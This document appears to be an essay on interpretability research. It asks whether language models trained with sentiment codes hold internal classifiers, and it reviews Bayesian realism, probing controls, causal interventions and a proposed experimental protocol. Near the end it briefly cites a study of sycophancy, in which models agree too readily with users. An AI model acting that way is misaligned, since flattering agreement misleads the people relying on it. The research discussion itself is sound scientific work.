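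The criterion of misrepresentation helps distinguish errors that occur because a network misrepresents the attribute from errors that occur because the conditional models fit poorly. Suppose an implied classifier labels the review "A triumph, if you enjoy watching paint dry" as positive. If the network has a state that wrongly represents the sentence as praise, correcting that state should make the sentence more probable under "negative". UniLID, the language identifier, instead made many of its mistakes because some of its tables fitted their languages poorly. The wrong answer appears only when the program compares the tables, and no single table contains a mistaken judgement about which language a text is in.

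### Real mechanism or "as if"?

Cognitive scientists have a similar dispute about people. Human judgements of motion, size and distance often come close to what Bayes' rule prescribes. Realists conclude that the brain holds something like prior and posterior probabilities and updates them. Instrumentalists think that Bayesian models are useful for predicting behaviour, but that this is no reason to believe the brain holds such probabilities.

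Many of them use three levels of analysis proposed by the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the steps it takes, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, argue that researchers often draw conclusions about the algorithmic level from findings at the computational level. An algorithm that only compares the strength of the evidence with a threshold may make the same choices as a Bayesian model, so the model's fit to people's choices does not by itself show that the mind applies Bayes' rule.

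We know the top-level algorithm of an implied classifier because somebody wrote the script, which applies Bayes' rule explicitly. We don't know how the network produces the probabilities that go into the rule, and the script doesn't show this. The comparison with a person judging a distance is also less close than it seems, because the person produces the judgement, whereas a conditional language model never outputs a label during either of its runs.

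In *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, Rescorla (2024) defends realism on general scientific grounds. When a theory explains a wide range of findings better than its rivals, we have reason to believe it is roughly true. The philosopher Ned Block objects that a system can simulate Bayesian inference without carrying it out. He cites an experiment on pea plants, which nobody thinks represent probabilities. Researchers divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, constant in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high and in the variable pot when it was low, much as a rational gambler would.

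Rescorla replies that the pea study offers no Bayesian model with a stated prior and precise predictions, whereas the best models of human perception have both. He also points to experiments in which people judge distances. Their estimates drift towards the average of the distances they have recently encountered, even without feedback, and realists can explain this as a change in the prior. Block thinks that whatever imitates a prior could also imitate a change in it. Rescorla accepts that this is possible but wants to see a rival model that explains the results equally well.

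Rescorla's standard favours the "as if" reading of the two review models, because two text predictors and a subtraction account for every label, and neither predictor needs a posterior. The argument from altered priors doesn't support internal representation either. If a user raises the prior for "positive" from 50% to 90%, the labels shift exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but the networks stay the same.

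A fairer comparison would be a model without codes, with a long run of mostly negative reviews in its context. If it then assigned a higher probability to criticism at the start of the next review, the network itself would have produced the change. That would be some evidence of an internal prior, though the network could also be repeating words from the earlier reviews.

Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, argue that the dispute conflates whether a model describes only inputs and outputs with whether to believe what it describes. This distinction applies well to the implied classifier, because one can accept that the posterior is a real property of the network's outputs without believing that the network computes it.

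Even very close agreement with Bayes' rule doesn't show that a model represents the attribute internally. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers that matched exact posteriors with errors between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a bit. According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), such results show that networks approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but not that training itself is Bayesian updating of the network's weights.

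*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) separates four easily confused claims: that a model acts as Bayes' rule prescribes, represents the right beliefs, acts on those beliefs, and turns them into choices in the right way. The paper's models recommended flights to a user whose preferences they had to infer. A model trained on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations matched that assistant 84% of the time, while one trained on users' true choices matched it 69% of the time. Probes detected beliefs about the user's preferences in both, but the model trained on true choices held more information about those preferences than its recommendations reflected.

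## Which experiments can tell an implied classifier from an internal one?

The most informative experiments change the network's internal states and check whether the implied classifier changes with them. Measuring the accuracy of a Bayes-rule classifier and a probe on the same model narrows the possibilities, but accuracy alone can't show whether the model has an internal classifier.

| Bayes-rule classifier | Probe | What the result shows |
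|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The outputs depend on the code in an informative way, and the states carry information about the attribute. The network may or may not use that information. |
| Good | Poor | The two runs differ enough to identify the label, but the probe found no readable state. Either there is none or the probe missed it. |
| Poor | Good | The states carry information that a comparison of the outputs under the two codes fails to bring out. |
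| Poor | Poor | The model may not have learned the attribute, or both tests may be too weak. |

A model whose predictions don't depend on its code could still produce the third result, because it might track praise and complaint to predict the next word. The second result would be consistent with a network like the shared LSTM, which only has to adjust each word's score. Most large models will probably produce the first result, which is the hardest to interpret.

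### What a probe can show

A probe that labels new texts accurately shows that the network's states carry information about the label, but much of the computation that produces the label may happen in the probe.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn when its labels are unrelated to the property being tested. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. As a control, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and trained the same probe to predict it. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag.

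A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, was right 97.2% of the time on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it did almost as well on random tags as on real ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

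*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random tags don't cleanly isolate the probe's contribution. It tested a method that had seemed highly selective by other measures, and the method still got 74.5% of random tags right. Each tag depends only on the word, and a network's states usually identify the word, so the states may already contain what the control task requires. A high control score is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the result came from the probe rather than the network.

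Even a faultless probe can't show that the network uses the attribute it detects. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. In one type of network, probes still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on mixed tenses.

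Most of that information came from ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. The letter was irrelevant to the answer, but probes could still detect it well above chance.

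A probe might find sentiment in the states of GeDi's guide model only because that model started out as an ordinary GPT-2, whether or not it needs that information now. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

### Probes and output probabilities compared

Several recent studies compare a probe with output probabilities from the same model, though without control codes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three models with seven to nine billion parameters generate 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions. A linear probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than did the answer's probability, its length-normalised probability, or the model's probability of "True" when asked whether the answer was right.

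The probe outperformed the best output score by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions and the output scores had no such training.

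The evidence from grammar is more mixed. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on English sentences and on copies they had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then tested the probes on other languages. With the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the probe scored a random grammatical Swedish sentence higher than a random ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for length-normalised log-probability.

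The probe also did better on this kind of comparison in Dutch, scoring 73% to log-probability's 63%. But when the two sentences were nearly identical apart from the error, log-probability was right 86% of the time and the probe 84%. Log-probability was also better at separating plausible sentences from implausible ones, and its scores correlated only weakly with the probe's. The probe was therefore not just measuring sentence probability.

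Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Comparing the probabilities of nearly identical sentences worked better than the probe overall, though not on every dataset.

The type of comparison seems to explain much of this. Differences in length, topic and vocabulary all affect the probabilities of unrelated sentences, but these influences mostly cancel when two sentences are nearly identical. They should also cancel for an implied classifier, which scores the same text under each code, so a probe that beats raw sentence probabilities won't necessarily beat an implied classifier. Razin's reward models, which scored either a hidden state or a log-probability ratio, also gave mixed results.

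### Changing the network's states

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to alter it. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible states. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length one, and $h$ is a state, then

$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

removes whatever $h$ contains along $w$ and leaves the rest alone. The network then finishes its computation from $h'$. Researchers can also add a multiple of $w$, or swap the component along $w$ between a positive and a negative text.

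In an early experiment of this kind, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. One unit separated positive from negative film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, while a classifier using all 4,096 reached 92.9%. Holding this "sentiment neuron" at +1 or −1 during generation made the network generate positive or negative reviews.

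They illustrated the effect with samples but did not count how often it worked. One of the samples meant to be negative opens with "Great little item" before the complaints begin.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, later showed that sentiment could also be read from many other units. On sentences from film reviews, a classifier using every unit was right 91.8% of the time, and 91.9% without the sentiment neuron. Using the neuron alone gave 88.5%, and using 100 randomly chosen units usually gave a higher accuracy.

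These results are compatible with Radford's, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from a classifier's inputs, not from the network while it generated text. They show that a classifier can read sentiment without the unit, but they don't test whether the unit drives generation. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) applies the same override to write reviews of a chosen sentiment. Forcing a unit to an extreme value shows that it can steer the text. Testing whether it normally does would require holding it at a neutral value and checking whether the network still keeps a review consistently positive.

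Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, came closer to this with transformers. They found a sentiment direction using short film reviews built from a template, then tested it on real ones. Removing the direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at labelling the reviews. A model that started at 90% accuracy would fall to about 60%. Removing the direction only at commas, where the network seems to store a summary of the preceding clause, caused almost half of that loss.

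Tigges and colleagues swapped the component along a chosen direction between positive and negative phrases. The model's preferred label flipped in 53.5% of cases when they had trained the direction specifically to change the output, 16.8% when they took it from a probe, and 0.6% when it was random. So the direction that was best for reading sentiment was a poor guide to the one the network relied on.

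Most of these tests measure the label the model gives when asked. Tigges and colleagues also added increasingly negative amounts of the direction while a model continued a glowing review, and the continuations gradually became hostile. This experiment tests generation, but they didn't compare the probability of a text under two codes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch in a probe for truth. They split the states of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into 16,384 components and ranked these by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how strongly the model's "True" or "False" answer responded to them. Only two components were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing components that ranked high on both flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for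 matching the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

Even a direction with a convincing name needs to be compared with random ones. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) tests how far several directions shift a model's sentiment judgements. A direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotion had less effect than the strongest of 50 random directions until the researchers removed noise from it. A direction trained on sentiment labels had the largest effect throughout.

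### Does training with labels weaken the internal classifier?

The most direct test is Higuchi and colleagues' experiment with artificial grammars. The networks had 12 layers, and each text began with five slots that held either labels or blanks, so that labelled and unlabelled texts had the same length.

After five tokens, probes did little better than chance on the networks trained with three or five labels. A text counted as correct only if separate linear classifiers got all five choices in its grammar right, which would happen one time in 32 by guessing. Probes of the network trained without labels did better, so the five tokens contained usable information.

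The same weakness appeared when the networks had to finish a text with the label slots blank. The table gives the percentage of grammatical results.

| Labels in training | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| One | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| Three | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Five | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

Labels therefore made the networks much worse at inferring the grammar from very short texts, though this effect mostly disappeared by ten tokens. A single label had no visible harmful effect. Higuchi and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Without a label, the network has to infer the grammar and then use it to predict the text. Training with labels makes prediction easier but gives the network less practice at inferring the grammar.

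They did not calculate the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for each label. Putting the labels first lowered the loss substantially, so the networks' predictions depended on the labels. Some of these networks may have implied a good classifier after five tokens, when the probes were still at chance, but nobody has checked.

An experiment on real web pages gave a more favourable result. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with information such as a page's address or a quality score, omitting it 10% of the time. They then withheld this information and probed the models for a document's topic, quality and author. The model trained without any such information had the lowest probe accuracy on all three.

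The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Fan and colleagues read the states at the 100th token, and by then the artificial grammars showed little difference either. Their three-layer probes can learn a lot by themselves. This applies to every model they compared, although some models' states may be easier to memorise from. Like Higuchi and colleagues, they left some texts unlabelled, so their results may not apply to a network that always receives its code.

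### A protocol for a conditional model

Suppose a team has a model with the codes "positive" and "negative" and a few thousand labelled reviews that it wasn't trained on. The team first measures how accurate the implied classifier is, and saves the log ratio for each token as well as the total. It then runs every review with the right code, with the wrong code and with no code. For a positive review, two kinds of state would give different readings:

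| Code in front | State that tracks the code | State that tracks the text |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | Positive | Positive |
| "negative" | Negative | Positive |
| None | No reliable reading | Positive |

Running the model without a code is a fair test only if it has trained on some texts without one, so the team should omit the code from perhaps 10% of the training texts. Comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained entirely without codes would show what the codes changed. *MAPLE* (2026) uses a similar design, with geographical labels present or absent in both training and testing. The team could also start from an open model already trained with labels, such as *Step 3.5 Flash*, although its labels describe a text's source and type, not its sentiment.

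**Probes.** The team trains one probe for the code and another for the review's sentiment, at every layer and after 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 tokens, and at commas and full stops. Each review should appear equally often with each code in the probe's training data, so that the code gives no clue to the sentiment. All versions of a review have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, because otherwise the probe could memorise the review's label. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which compares probes with models' yes-or-no answers, keeps its paired questions together for the same reason.

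A sentiment probe should fail when applied before the first word of the review, where only the code is available. Li and Kim ran a similar check just before the point where a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence diverge, and their probes scored within three percentage points of probes trained on shuffled labels.

**Vocabulary.** Because a review's words already carry its sentiment, the team needs to know how accurately a probe could predict sentiment from words alone. It can train a word-count classifier on the same labelled reviews, and probe an untrained copy of the network. It can also test the probe on opinions expressed in words absent from the probe's training data, and on phrases such as "not at all dull". As a control task, it could give every film a random label, train a probe to predict those labels from reviews, and test it on new reviews of the same films.

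Experiments should also control for position. If long reviews tend to be negative, a state that encodes only the amount of preceding text will appear to detect negativity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a problem of this kind by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. A probe must outperform one trained on those shuffled labels to show that it uses more than position.

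**Interventions.** The team removes or shifts the sentiment direction in the runs under both codes, then recalculates the log ratios. It should try the probe's direction and also a direction trained to change these ratios, as Tigges and colleagues did for labels, and test both on new reviews.

The experiment should measure whether shifting the state changes the ratio of the text's probabilities under the two codes, since the probabilities can change while their ratio stays the same. In the earlier example, "but" after "A dull film" had a probability of 0.30 under "positive" and 0.05 under "negative", a log ratio of 1.79. If shifting the state from criticism towards praise changes these to 0.05 and 0.20, the log ratio becomes −1.39. "But" is now evidence for "negative", so the implied classifier depends on that state. If the shift instead halves both probabilities, to 0.15 and 0.025, the state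 affects what the model writes, but the log ratio is still 1.79.

Changing the state after "film" can't affect the log ratio for "dull", because the network has already predicted that word. In a short review, one such word may supply most of the evidence, so the total log ratio could barely change even if the network tracks sentiment. The team should therefore add up the ratios for the tokens after "film" separately.

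The runs without a code allow a further check. A prediction without a code is a weighted average of the predictions with each code. So if a state works as an estimate of which code fits, shifting it towards "positive" should raise the probability of the words that the code "positive" favours.

The team should compare each intervention with interventions along, say, 50 random directions, scaled to change the state by the same amount. If the sentiment direction were no different from these, it would have the largest effect of the 51 only about 2% of the time. The team should also confirm that the intervention hasn't made the network worse at predicting text in general, and that probes for unrelated attributes, such as the type of film, still work.

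One failed intervention is weak evidence that a model has no internal classifier. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models that agree too readily with their users, found two kinds of agreement that could be distinguished in a model's states but not changed separately by a simple shift in those states. It notes that changing smaller parts of the network might have worked. The team therefore needs a positive control. The same methods should be able to find and alter the state that carries the code, which the network must use if its predictions depend on the code. They should also find sentiment in the twin trained without codes.

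There would be evidence against an internal classifier if a model's implied classifier were accurate and the positive control succeeded, but its later log ratios responded no more to changes along sentiment directions than to changes along random ones, at any layer or position. The evidence would be stronger if the sentiment probes also did no better than word counts. If the probes did well, the network would contain information about sentiment that had no effect on its predictions that these tests could detect.
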